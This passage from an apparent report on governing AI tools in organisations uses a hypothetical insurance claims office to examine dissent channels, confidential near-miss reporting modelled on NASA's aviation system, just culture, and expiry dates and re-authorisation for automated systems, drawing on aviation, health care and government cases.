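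Secrecy can even make people doubt that a message exists. Staff of the US Agency for International Development won a 2025 award for a Dissent Channel message, and one of the winners told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied there was such a message. An objector should therefore receive a dated, numbered receipt.

Officials who expect someone to read the record may also avoid creating one, as officials in Australia did when they left legal advice in draft. A record that emerges years later helps investigators more than it helps the people harmed in the meantime. The duty to answer can prevent harm only if there is a consequence for missing the deadline.

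### An objection at the claims office

Suppose the reviewer has found six wrongful refusals of flood claims. The office could handle her objection like this:

1. She sends the six files to a named person in the insurer's risk department, who doesn't report to the claims manager. A colleague or contractor could do the same.
2. Within two days she receives a receipt, and she and the manager agree on one sentence that states the question, such as whether the AI misreads the exclusion for groundwater.
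3. Until there is an answer, either staff decide those claims without the AI or a named executive signs a statement accepting the risk.
4. Someone who can judge flood claims examines her files and a fresh random sample. Within 20 working days, the risk department decides and responds to each of her points in writing.
5. If she disagrees or hears nothing by the deadline, the matter goes to the board's risk committee.
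6. A year later, someone outside her department compares her ratings and assignments with those of similar colleagues.

If each objection takes about ten hours to investigate, six a year would take 60 hours, roughly a third of the time needed for one blind re-review of 500 drafts. If far more arrive, the office can investigate the most serious first, as long as someone other than the claims manager ranks them.

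The office may instead receive no objections. To find out why, it can have an outside firm run an anonymous survey each year that asks reviewers whether they have seen a serious problem they did not raise. If eight of the 20 say yes, the manager can't take the lack of objections as a sign that the AI is working well.

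## Confidential near-miss reporting and just culture

Confidential near-miss reporting lets people describe what went wrong without being punished for it. For example, a reviewer who approves a wrong AI draft and notices an hour later has learned something that a blind sample might take months to reveal, but she has a reason to keep quiet because the mistake is partly hers. A dissent channel is of little use to her because she isn't objecting to anyone's decision.

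*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* gives two reasons for collecting such reports in hospitals. Many near misses usually precede a harmful event and have the same causes, and the people who were there can describe conditions that others would struggle to reconstruct later. The reports help only if someone acts on them, which hospitals have had particular trouble doing.

### What counts as a near miss

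The table shows which events in work done with AI count as near misses, meaning errors that could have caused harm but didn't.

| Event | Near miss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer checks an AI-drafted brief and finds an invented court case | Yes | Without the check, she would have filed it |
| A doctor overrides an AI's suggestion of ten times the right dose | Yes | The dose could have injured the patient |
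| An AI summary omits a penicillin allergy and nobody notices, but the doctor prescribes another drug | Yes | Only luck protected the patient |
| A claims reviewer rewords a clumsy but accurate letter | No | The letter could not have harmed anyone |
| A claims reviewer corrects the date on a letter | Doubtful | The date matters only if a deadline depends on it |
| An insurer wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant doesn't appeal | No | The claimant has lost money, so harm has occurred |

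A near-miss report is more valuable when only luck prevented harm than when someone caught the error, because every safeguard failed. It is also harder to write, since a doctor who missed a patient's allergy has to report her own mistake, whereas one who overrode a wrong dose reports a machine's.

Staff can't report every correction they make. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, a US hospital group, said its evaluations of AI-drafted medical notes found several errors per patient encounter, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day and found two errors in each note would have 40 reports to write every day.

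Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that seem wrong or strange. At Duke Health, staff use the ordinary safety reporting system for events that harmed or could have harmed a patient, and the form has a flag for AI. Less serious problems, such as a tool that fits poorly into the workflow, go into a separate repository.

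The claims office could divide its reports in the same way. Its reviewers correct 160 drafts a month at launch, and at 15 minutes each, full reports on all of them would take 40 hours. The office could require a full report only if the error might have cost a claimant more than $1,000, or if it got past the reviewer and was stopped only by luck. If one correction in ten met the first condition, reviewers would spend four hours a month on 16 full reports. For the other corrections, they would record the type of error with one click, so that a hundred small misreadings of the same clause would still show up as a pattern.

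The threshold for reporting an event should depend on the harm it could have caused. If the threshold depended on actual harm, staff would report almost no near misses, because by definition a near miss harms nobody.

### How a report passes through NASA

The best-known confidential scheme is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began after a fatal crash that repeated an earlier near miss. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots. Six weeks later the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake at the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines.

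The FAA regulates pilots and can punish them, so it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else describes the event on a form. A detachable section called the ID strip carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They pass information about accidents to accident investigators, and information about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names left in.
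3. If the report describes a hazard that someone needs to fix, NASA sends an alert without names to an organization that can do so.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify details.
5. NASA stamps the ID strip and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no copy, removes anything else that could identify people, and destroys the original report.
6. Reports that the analysts select for fuller study enter a public database.

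Reporters also receive limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within 10 days, and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality since NASA began running it.

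NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 106,087 in all of 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports.

NASA cannot correct hazards itself, so it relies on others to act on its alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X on an area of closed pavement. After another, the FAA found a discrepancy between two charts and arranged a correction. An insurer that copies the system would therefore have to decide who must respond to an alert, and by when.

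### Just culture and a reviewer with a quota

A just culture punishes reckless or intentional misconduct but not honest mistakes. Psych Safety's *Just Culture* traces the idea to psychologist James Reason's 1997 book on organizational accidents and credits David Marx with extending it to health care. Marx says managers should console people who make human errors and coach those who engage in at-risk behaviour, such as taking a shortcut without appreciating its danger. He reserves punishment for people who consciously disregard a serious risk.

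Reviewers who use Reason's decision tree to judge an unsafe act consider whether the person meant to do harm, whether they knowingly broke a procedure, and whether that procedure was workable. They also apply the substitution test by considering whether a peer with similar training would have done the same in the same circumstances. If so, blaming the individual is unlikely to prevent the next error.

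Suppose the claims office has cut its team to six reviewers, who must each clear 80 drafts a day. In an eight-hour day, that allows six minutes for a check that should take ten. One reviewer approves a wrong refusal without opening the original policy, although the manual requires her to open it. She didn't intend the error, but she knowingly broke a procedure, and a manager who considered only these facts would discipline her.

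The next question in the tree is whether the procedure was workable, and under this quota it wasn't. The office can then run the substitution test as an experiment by putting the same draft, with a new name, into the other five reviewers' queues on an ordinary day. If three of them approve it, the quota is a more likely cause than her character. Even if each reviewer catches 80% of errors, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five will miss a given error, so a good reviewer can make this mistake.

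The answer would change if the log showed that she had approved all 80 drafts in 20 minutes and spent the rest of the day on something else. Her peers had the same quota and did not do that, so the insurer could fairly treat her conduct as reckless.

The substitution test can miss drift because it judges people against current practice. If all six reviewers skim, each of them passes. Slides from the Centre for Innovative Human Systems, which reproduce a version of Reason's tree adapted for the airline Qantas, list routine non-compliance among the challenges for just culture. The office can use the test to help decide whether to punish someone, but it still needs a fixed standard, such as blind re-review, to decide whether the practice is acceptable.

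### Dekker's objection

In *Just culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) argues that these schemes for drawing a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour wrongly assume that culpability is a fixed property of the act. He thinks people construct culpability when they choose how to describe an incident, so the most important question is who gets to draw the line.

"She skipped a mandatory check" and "she met the quota her manager set" both accurately describe what the reviewer in the claims office did. If the claims manager decides the case, he will probably prefer the first description because the second implicates him. He can apply Reason's decision tree in good faith without ever examining the quota.

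Dekker also told AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety website, that people in the American debate tend to treat just culture as a way to hold employees accountable without stopping the flow of safety information. He proposes a restorative approach instead, in which people give an account of what happened and the organization asks who was hurt and what they need.

The objection is persuasive about who should decide, but someone still has to decide. An insurer must do something about a reviewer who approves 80 drafts unread, and staff may report less if they don't know what the insurer will punish. Someone from the risk department and a working reviewer chosen by colleagues could decide these cases together. They would judge the file before learning whether the claimant suffered, because knowing that an error did harm makes it look more obvious than it was. They should also be able to find that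 the quota was at fault.

### Denmark before and after the 2001 law

In Denmark, aviation incident reporting fell after reports lost their confidentiality. In 1997 the aviation authority had to reveal the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom-of-information law. Airlines and other operators complained, and in 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996, according to slides by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007).

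In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that made flight safety reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. The law also made it an offence to breach that confidentiality, as SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, who headed incident investigation at the air traffic control company Naviair.

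Flying can't have become sixty times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from a greater willingness, or obligation, to report. The law changed several things at once, so the figures can't separate the effect of the protection from that of the new duty. But even with a duty to report, controllers who feared punishment could have hidden many minor events, and the fall after 1997 suggests that confidentiality mattered by itself.

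The reports also led to action. In a paper for ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, Denmark described finding many potential runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The authority and the companies that ran the services took steps to prevent them. The authority also published yearly summaries that included what it had done, so reporters could see that someone had read their reports.

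### Why hospital reports often change little

Hospitals have collected incident reports for decades with less success. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services estimated that hospital reporting systems captured 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered. The reports that hospitals did receive led to few changes in policy or practice. ECRI, a US nonprofit, put the share of harm that health systems capture at about half in its 2026 list of patient-safety concerns, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. The two estimates may not count the same things, so the difference doesn't show that reporting has improved.

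ECRI blames complicated reporting systems and the lack of a just culture, according to TechTarget (2026). Both explanations are plausible, but ECRI has a commercial interest in the second because it bought The Just Culture Company in 2024.

Some hospitals also assign reports to people who have little time to read them. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* surveyed staff who write and process reports. Those who process them are often unit managers with many other duties, and some compiled statistics by hand because the software was slow or poorly designed.

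The response to a report may be too weak to prevent another error. Caroccini, Gonçalves and Bohomol (2026), in *Analysis of incident reports in information systems for patient safety management*, studied reports of serious incidents and deaths at Brazilian health facilities. About half of the reports arrived more than 30 days after the event. Informal guidance was prominent among the measures aimed at staff. Such guidance may help one nurse for a while, but the conditions that misled her remain for everyone else.

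A claims office could publish a short monthly list of what reviewers reported and what changed. If the only changes listed are reminders to be careful, the office's near-miss system has the same problem.

### Whether reporting prevents accidents

There is good evidence that reports can reveal hazards, but much less that reporting reduces accidents. NASA credits its system with contributing to rules such as the 1981 ban on unnecessary activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, but acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since the system began in 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, and no comparable country went without reporting to serve as a control.

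A smaller example from medicine shows a more direct path from report to remedy. APSF's *The Anesthesia Incident Reporting System (AIRS)* describes how reports drew attention to a complication of ERCP, an endoscopic procedure on the bile ducts. Doctors now commonly inflate the bowel with carbon dioxide, which reduces the risk, and the system has received few reports of the complication in ten years. APSF thinks the complication may have become less common, but acknowledges that voluntary reports can't establish how often it happens.

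Studies that compare whole hospitals are less encouraging. In 2015, Ann-Marie Howell and colleagues analysed millions of reports from English hospitals and found no association between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality. A hospital may report more either because it has more problems or because it is better at finding them, so this result doesn't prove that reporting is useless.

The number of reports is the number of near misses multiplied by the share that people report. In the claims office, it could rise while safety improved:

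| Year | Near misses above the threshold | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Second | 150 | 40% | 60 |

Near misses had fallen by a quarter, but a manager who looked only at the last column would conclude that the office had become 50% worse. A manager with a target of fewer reports could meet it by making people afraid to report.

Real reporting figures are equally ambiguous. Reports to NASA fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. In the first half of 2025, monthly reports from US charter operators in one programme fell from 210 to 146. ACSF's *2025 ASAP Mid-Year Safety Review* (2025) lists winter weather, better performance and lower participation as possible reasons.

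The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to determine trends, because reporting is voluntary and NASA investigates only the cases that lead to alerts. The FAA also notes that some pilots may file mainly to limit their liability. Offering immunity could therefore skew a database toward punishable errors and away from equally dangerous events for which nobody could be blamed.

The claims office can estimate the share of near misses that go unreported, because its software keeps every correction. Staff could read 500 of the year's 1,920 corrections and would find about 50 that met the threshold. They would send those file numbers to whoever receives the reports, who would reply only with how many had a matching report. The estimate covers only errors that reviewers caught, because those stopped by luck alone leave no correction in the log.

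### Public databases and private reports about AI

The two main public collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies. The AI Incident Database was explicitly inspired by aviation. But both collections rely mainly on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains, so they mostly contain events that journalists have noticed. An error that a reviewer corrects in the course of routine work, such as a misread flood clause, is unlikely to appear in either.

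Anyone may submit an incident to the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository, but *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that neither gives people an incentive to do so. In May 2024 the two held 657 and 905 incidents respectively, fewer in total than the number of aviation safety reports NASA receives in a week. They remain useful for learning what kinds of harm are possible, but not how often those harms occur or which ones staff routinely prevent.

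Law has a similar gap. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about filings with content that AI invented. A case enters the list only after a court has dealt with the problem, so the list leaves out false citations that lawyers catch before filing. Deployers in some fields are also legally required to report serious incidents, but these requirements generally apply after harm has occurred or when it is close.

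Health care has begun to build channels for reporting problems earlier. ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service that has taken reports about medical devices since 1972, now also takes reports of errors and near misses involving AI. Clinicians can report directly to ECRI, which investigates, tells them what it found, and can also warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

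ECRI's own survey suggests that even a good reporting channel would miss many problems, because people can't report AI mistakes they don't recognize. Of 124 respondents, mostly people in charge of quality, safety or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they thought was wrong or misleading, and 35% weren't sure whether they had. The survey was small, and ECRI published it while asking for more reports.

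Pennsylvania's reporting system has the same difficulty. The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) found very few reports that named AI as a cause. In most of the reports it sampled, AI had helped detect or prevent a problem, such as a finding a person had missed on a scan. The Authority cautions that staff may not know a device uses AI, or may not mention it. It asks them to write "AI" and the name of the software in the report.

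The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* that hospitals report AI-related events to an independent organization that can share the lessons. They call this blinded reporting, and one aim is to keep the hospital's identity from the rest of the field. This protects the hospital from embarrassment, but it does not protect a nurse who fears her own manager.

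### When the software already knows who did it

An AI tool can record who opened each draft, how long they looked at it and what they changed. A reviewer who leaves her name off a report could therefore still be easy to identify.

The claims office handles about 1,000 flood claims a month, or nearly 50 each working day. Suppose the groundwater exclusion matters in one in ten. A report that gives the clause and the day narrows the search to about five files, and the amount of the claim would probably identify one. If the report gives only the clause and the past quarter, about 300 files fit, and any of the office's 20 reviewers could have handled the one with the error. The receiver can remove the day and the amount and still tell the office which clause the AI misreads.

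Such details are easier to remove when the reports come from many organizations. A trade association could collect reports from 40 insurers that use the same product and send the pooled results to the vendor. The organization that collects the reports can also be from outside the industry. NASA, for example, runs a similar system for US railways with the Federal Railroad Administration.

An outside body that receives near-miss reports can't protect a reviewer from a manager who searches the logs for other reasons. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals track how clinicians use AI tools and remove access for serious misuse. They also want more near misses reported, and ask policymakers to consider legal safe harbours for organizations that share information. But a clinician who knows about the tracking may decide it is safer not to report a near miss.

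Airlines collect similar data from flight recorders. In many of their monitoring programmes, only a gatekeeper, often from the pilots' union, can link a recording to a crew. An insurer could likewise let managers see team results but require approval from outside the claims department to look up a named person. The software should record each of these searches, and staff should know who reads that record.

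The most useful lesson from ASRS is that a report can protect the person who filed it even if the mistake is discovered another way. The FAA can act on a violation it discovers from another source, but a pilot who reported it in time and meets the other conditions can avoid the penalty by producing the stamped ID strip. The claims office could give each reviewer who reports a mistake a dated receipt. If the manager later found the same mistake in the log, the receipt would rule out discipline unless the reviewer had been reckless.

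An error that has already affected a claimant needs separate treatment. If the receiver removed the file number, the office couldn't reopen the file and the claimant would go without the money. The receiver could instead send the number to a small team that corrects decisions and has no say over anyone's pay or rating. The manager might still guess who was involved, so the reviewer would have to rely on her receipt.

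An insurer's promise is weaker than a federal rule. A new manager could withdraw it, and a court might order the insurer to hand over the reports, much as a disclosure law required Denmark's aviation authority to do. The insurer can limit the risk from a court order by deleting names as soon as it has issued the receipt, but only a confidentiality law like Denmark's would make it an offence to reveal what a reviewer had reported.

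## Expiry dates and re-authorization of automated systems

The claims office can keep using an AI system even when blind samples, objections and near-miss reports show that it is doing badly, because nobody has to decide to continue. A sunset clause requires that decision by ending a permission on a set date unless someone renews it. Under such a clause, an insurer's three-month trial of letting an AI settle small claims alone would have stopped after three months.

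Periodic re-authorization means deciding again, at intervals, whether a system may continue. Unlike with a scheduled review, the system stops if the decision isn't made on time. Suppose an office uses an AI to draft decisions and misses a June 30 deadline to review it. The AI keeps drafting on July 1 if the deadline was for a scheduled review, but stops if June 30 was a sunset date, when its authorization expired. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals* identifies two parts of a sunset law: a threat of elimination that forces lawmakers to act, and a framework for evaluating past performance, which is the only part a scheduled review has.

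### The argument for an expiry date

The case for sunset clauses rests on three premises:

1. Drift feeds on defaults. Temporary permissions become permanent because continuing takes no effort and stopping does.
2. If the default is to stop, whoever wants the system has to produce fresh evidence that it deserves to continue.
3. Decision-makers who see poor evidence will let the system lapse.

The legal scholar Gersen argues that temporary legislation gives lawmakers better information and more control over the agenda. At the claims office, a manager who fears the result of an ordinary review can gain time by postponing it, but under a sunset clause he would lose the system if he did.

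All three premises have to hold. If the third fails, the office will produce a renewal file every year and approve it every year.

### State sunset laws since 1976

Colorado passed the first state sunset law in 1976, and 34 other states had followed by the end of 1981. Most states began with regulatory agencies such as licensing boards, which would close on a set date unless the legislature voted to keep them. Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, surveyed all 35 states for Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the laws. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, counted more recent results in 11 states.

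| States and period | Reviews | Share that ended in termination |
|---|---|---|
| 35 states, 1976–1981 | Nearly 1,500 | Almost 20% |
| 11 states, 2005–2014 | 505 | 21% |
| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 11% |

Many of the terminated bodies had few defenders. Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was still functioning. Ohio, which reviews many small boards and temporary committees, accounted for 79 of the 104 terminations that Baugus and Bose counted. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware carried out 48 reviews between them and terminated nothing. Some terminations were closer to reorganizations. Maryland abolished its board for electrologists, who remove hair with an electric current, and created an electrology committee under its nursing board.

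An insurer's AI system resembles an active licensing board more than an inactive committee, because people depend on it and will defend it. Stephens found that when legislators rejected sunset reviewers' advice, they did so mainly because of pressure from professional associations. The system's vendor and the claims-office manager who bought it would have similar reasons to lobby for its renewal.

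Most terminations also seem to have come early. Daniels, in *Termination, Innovation and the American States*, cites surveys that counted 271 terminations by 1982 and about 325 by January 1989, an increase of only about 54. By then, twelve states had repealed or suspended their laws.

Sunset laws led to reviews, but these did not always produce evidence. Almost half of the states told Stephens that they lacked adequate measures of agency performance. In 1977 Alabama's House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours. Idaho's administrative rules expire every year unless renewed, and a study by Schwartz, quoted by the Idaho Freedom Foundation, found that they were "more or less automatically extended".

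A review can still be useful when it doesn't end anything. About a third of the agencies in Stephens's survey continued in modified form, and in a third of the states, agencies fixed problems before a review. This is some of the best evidence for sunset clauses, although it comes from the officials who ran the reviews.

It is unclear whether the benefits justify the cost. The median review in Stephens's survey took 500 staff hours. A Nevada study cited by Baugus and Bose credited Texas with saving $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews over 27 years. But Jonathan Waller, whose research they also cite, found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without sunset laws. South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 because reviews cost far more than they saved, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). By contrast, March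 (1982), in *Colorado's Sunset Review 1976‐1981*, describes a process of trial and error that eventually became cost-effective.

The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* gives the most favourable estimate, that adopting sunset provisions was associated with a rise of about 27% in GDP per person within ten years. An effect that large is hard to believe because the laws mostly covered agencies and boards, and the estimate shrinks when Ryan Quandt and his co-author exclude states without a good match for comparison. They also found that the gains tapered off after about five years. Their explanation for this is more plausible: early reviews eliminated weak agencies, and the remaining ones learned how to pass.

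Quandt concludes that the threat of expiry has to be credible. According to *New Research* from the Cicero Institute, his employer, the clearest success among laws that set expiry dates for rules was in Tennessee, where new administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Idaho renews its rules almost automatically, so a short term alone can't make the threat credible.

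### Authorization to operate

US federal agencies have long put expiry dates on permission to use computer systems. Before an agency runs a system, a senior official reads an assessment of the system's security and signs an authorization to operate, accepting responsibility for the remaining risk. Under older federal rules, the agency had to reauthorize the system at least every three years, and sooner after a significant change.

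An agency can keep a system running after its authorization expires. In November 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, reported that 21 systems had been due for a new authorization that year and that 11 were running without one. He advised OPM's director to consider shutting such systems down. OPM kept them running, and in April 2015 its chief information officer extended all the expired authorizations with a memo.

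The U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept using systems after their authorizations expired, because it needed them and nothing enforced the expiry dates. In mid-2015 OPM disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 20 million people, though the lapsed authorizations did not necessarily contribute to the theft.

Agencies have since moved towards continuous authorization, in which monitoring tools give the responsible official up-to-date information and the official can withdraw permission at any time. This change makes sense because a system may change many times in three years, leaving the original assessment out of date. However, federal guidance allows an agency with a strong monitoring programme to drop the end date, so that the system runs by default until someone stops it.

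An insurer would do well to keep both monitoring and an expiry date for an AI system. Monitoring can detect a change in March that an annual renewal would not catch until December, and an expiry date forces a decision even if nobody is checking the monitor.

### Canada's directive

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and applies to systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions or to help officials make them. A department answers a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels according to how serious and reversible its effects could be. The department publishes the result before using the system.

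The requirements increase with the level. From the second level up, a qualified expert must review the system, who may come from another government body, a university or a contractor. At the third level, the department's most senior official must approve the system's use. At the fourth, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision in each case.

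Canada's directive requires re-authorization but sets no expiry date. Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, but missing an update does not automatically end permission to use the system. As first written, the directive also excluded systems that departments had acquired before April 2020, even though older systems have had the most time to drift.

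### A deadline in Washington

The United States came closer to a true expiry date with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), from the White House budget office (OMB). The memorandum gave agencies until April 3, 2026, to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as decisions about access to insurance or credit.

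An agency has to test a high-impact AI system before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train its operators, and provide human oversight, appeals and a way to give feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the impact assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. If a high-impact use does not meet the minimum practices, the agency must safely end that use.

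An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must certify each year that the waiver is still valid. Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and meet certain other conditions.

Once a system has met the requirements, its permission has no end date. An agency that later neglects its monitoring should stop using the system, but this depends on someone noticing the neglect. The memorandum sets an expiry date only for the council of chief AI officers, which will end after five years unless OMB's director extends it.

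After the deadline, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described several ways that some agencies had dealt with their high-impact systems. FedScoop had contacted 28 agencies, and several did not respond. In July the Department of Homeland Security published a late update to its AI inventory, which FedScoop examined in *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*.

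| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Report on the required practices | Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses |
| Withdraw the system | Veterans Affairs retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Change the label | Energy reclassified two uses, including Copilot for Microsoft 365, as not high-impact |
| Call it a pilot | Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to pilot status |
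| Continue with work unfinished | NASA had not completed an independent review of its only high-impact use |

The deadline may have led ICE to retire its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to evade detection, and a new tool for screening résumés. Waivers were rare, perhaps because agencies had easier ways to avoid the requirements. Customs and Border Protection, for example, reclassified an identity-checking tool as not high-impact without explaining why, and deleted the information it had published about safeguards.

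Agencies have a reason to avoid the "high impact" label because the duty to stop depends on it. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, the Department of Health and Human Services applied the label to two of nearly 450 uses, while Veterans Affairs applied it to 59% of its uses. The departments do different work, but both deal with people's health.

It isn't always clear which uses count as high-impact. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses, and its inspector general later said it needed better classifications for such uses (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)). In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026)).

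Even when an agency accepts the high-impact label, it may not stop using a system that falls short. A Treasury watchdog examined five high-impact systems in use at the Internal Revenue Service and found no documented impact assessment for two, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. The IRS agreed to finish its assessments by November 2026, seven months after its deadline to complete them or stop using the systems.

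A claims office could avoid the argument over labels by putting an expiry date on every use of AI that affects a live claim. It could still ask for less evidence when the possible harm is small.

### What actually ends a system

Few laws give an AI system an expiry date, but France passed one in 2023, before the Paris Olympics. Until March 31, 2025, it let the authorities test software that searched surveillance video for abandoned objects, dangerous crowding and other signs of risk. An independent committee found that the software's performance varied widely between tasks. Parliament voted to extend the trial anyway, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it was too loosely related to the rest of the bill. The government then put an extension into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

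The French expiry date made the government seek new permission and ensured there was an evaluation. But parliament did not let the trial end despite the mixed evaluation, and a procedural fault blocked the first extension. The case supports the premise that expiry dates produce fresh evidence much better than the premise that decision-makers will act on it.

Contracts expire more often than legal permissions do. US federal agencies have relied heavily on trial periods and discounts from AI companies, and the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office expects federal use of AI to slow as these deals run out, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. Someone has to look at the price when a contract ends, but price is not a reliable measure of a system's accuracy.

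Studies of abandoned algorithms suggest that systems usually end for reasons other than an expiry date. In 2022 Joanna Redden and colleagues examined 61 automated systems that public bodies in several countries had paused or cancelled. Common reasons included officials' doubts about whether a system worked, legal challenges, press investigations and public protest. The Australian government, for example, abandoned Robodebt after setbacks in court.

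Nari Johnson and colleagues analysed 40 abandoned algorithms in 2024 and described six phases of abandonment, which can repeat. Someone discovers a problem, people diagnose it and tell others, critics and the organization discuss it, the organization decides what to do, and the system ends. This study included only systems that organizations dropped because of actual or possible harm, so outside pressure was bound to feature prominently. Both studies also relied on publicly known cases.

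It is not unusual for agencies to retire AI systems quietly. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies had retired roughly 9% of the about 3,600 uses in a list they compiled before the April deadline. The percentage doesn't show whether they retired the bad ones.

People whose claims are wrongly refused often have no journalist or lawyer to take up their case, and a claims office can make many small mistakes without causing a scandal. An expiry date would be most valuable for a system used in such an office, if the office were in a position to refuse renewal.

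### When refusing renewal is an empty threat

Suppose permission to use the AI on flood claims is due for renewal. The AI gets 120 of the month's 1,000 flood drafts wrong, and the share of these errors that reviewers catch has fallen to 40%, so 72 reach claimants. If staff decided these claims themselves and got 5% wrong, 50 errors would reach claimants, so refusing renewal would prevent 22 wrong decisions a month.

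It would also take 20 more minutes per claim, or about 333 hours a month, which is full-time work for two people. If a wrong decision costs a claimant $2,000 and an hour of work costs $60, the monthly gain from stopping is

22 × $2,000 − 333 × $60 ≈ $24,000.

Stopping has a one-off cost as well. If *g* is the monthly gain, *T* the number of months that the approver considers, and *C* the one-off cost, refusing renewal is worthwhile when

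*gT* > *C*.

If the office still has two spare people who can decide flood claims, *C* might be $20,000, the cost of the handover. If it has let them go, replacing them might take six months. Meanwhile, the team would have only the 167 hours a month that it now spends reviewing flood drafts, enough to decide roughly 333 claims. The other 667 each month would join a queue, which would reach 4,000 after six months. At $100 for each delayed claim, plus $50,000 for hiring and training, *C* would be $450,000.

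| | Skilled staff remain | Skilled staff have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from stopping over 12 months | $288,000 | $288,000 |
| One-off cost of stopping | $20,000 | $450,000 |
| Better choice over 12 months | Refuse renewal | Renew |

The AI makes the same errors in both columns. Because the office has cut staff, refusing to renew a mediocre system is now too expensive. The manager and the approver both know this, so the manager has little reason to improve the system before the renewal date.

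Annual renewal can help entrench the system. Stopping it would cost $450,000 and bring gains of $24,000 a month, so the gains would take almost 19 months to cover the cost. An approver who looks only one year ahead will therefore renew every year, even though refusing once would have been better for claimants and the insurer together. The approver should consider the likely gains over several years.

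The calculation also assumes that the approver counts the claimants' losses. If most of the 22 errors are wrongful refusals, they save the insurer money. An approver responsible only for the budget would see that stopping the system adds about $20,000 a month in wages, and would see no benefit from it.

Some public bodies may already have too few staff to do the work without their AI systems. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) attributes the view in its title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. An agency that can't spare people to check an AI system's work is unlikely to have enough people to do that work itself.

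### Making it possible to refuse

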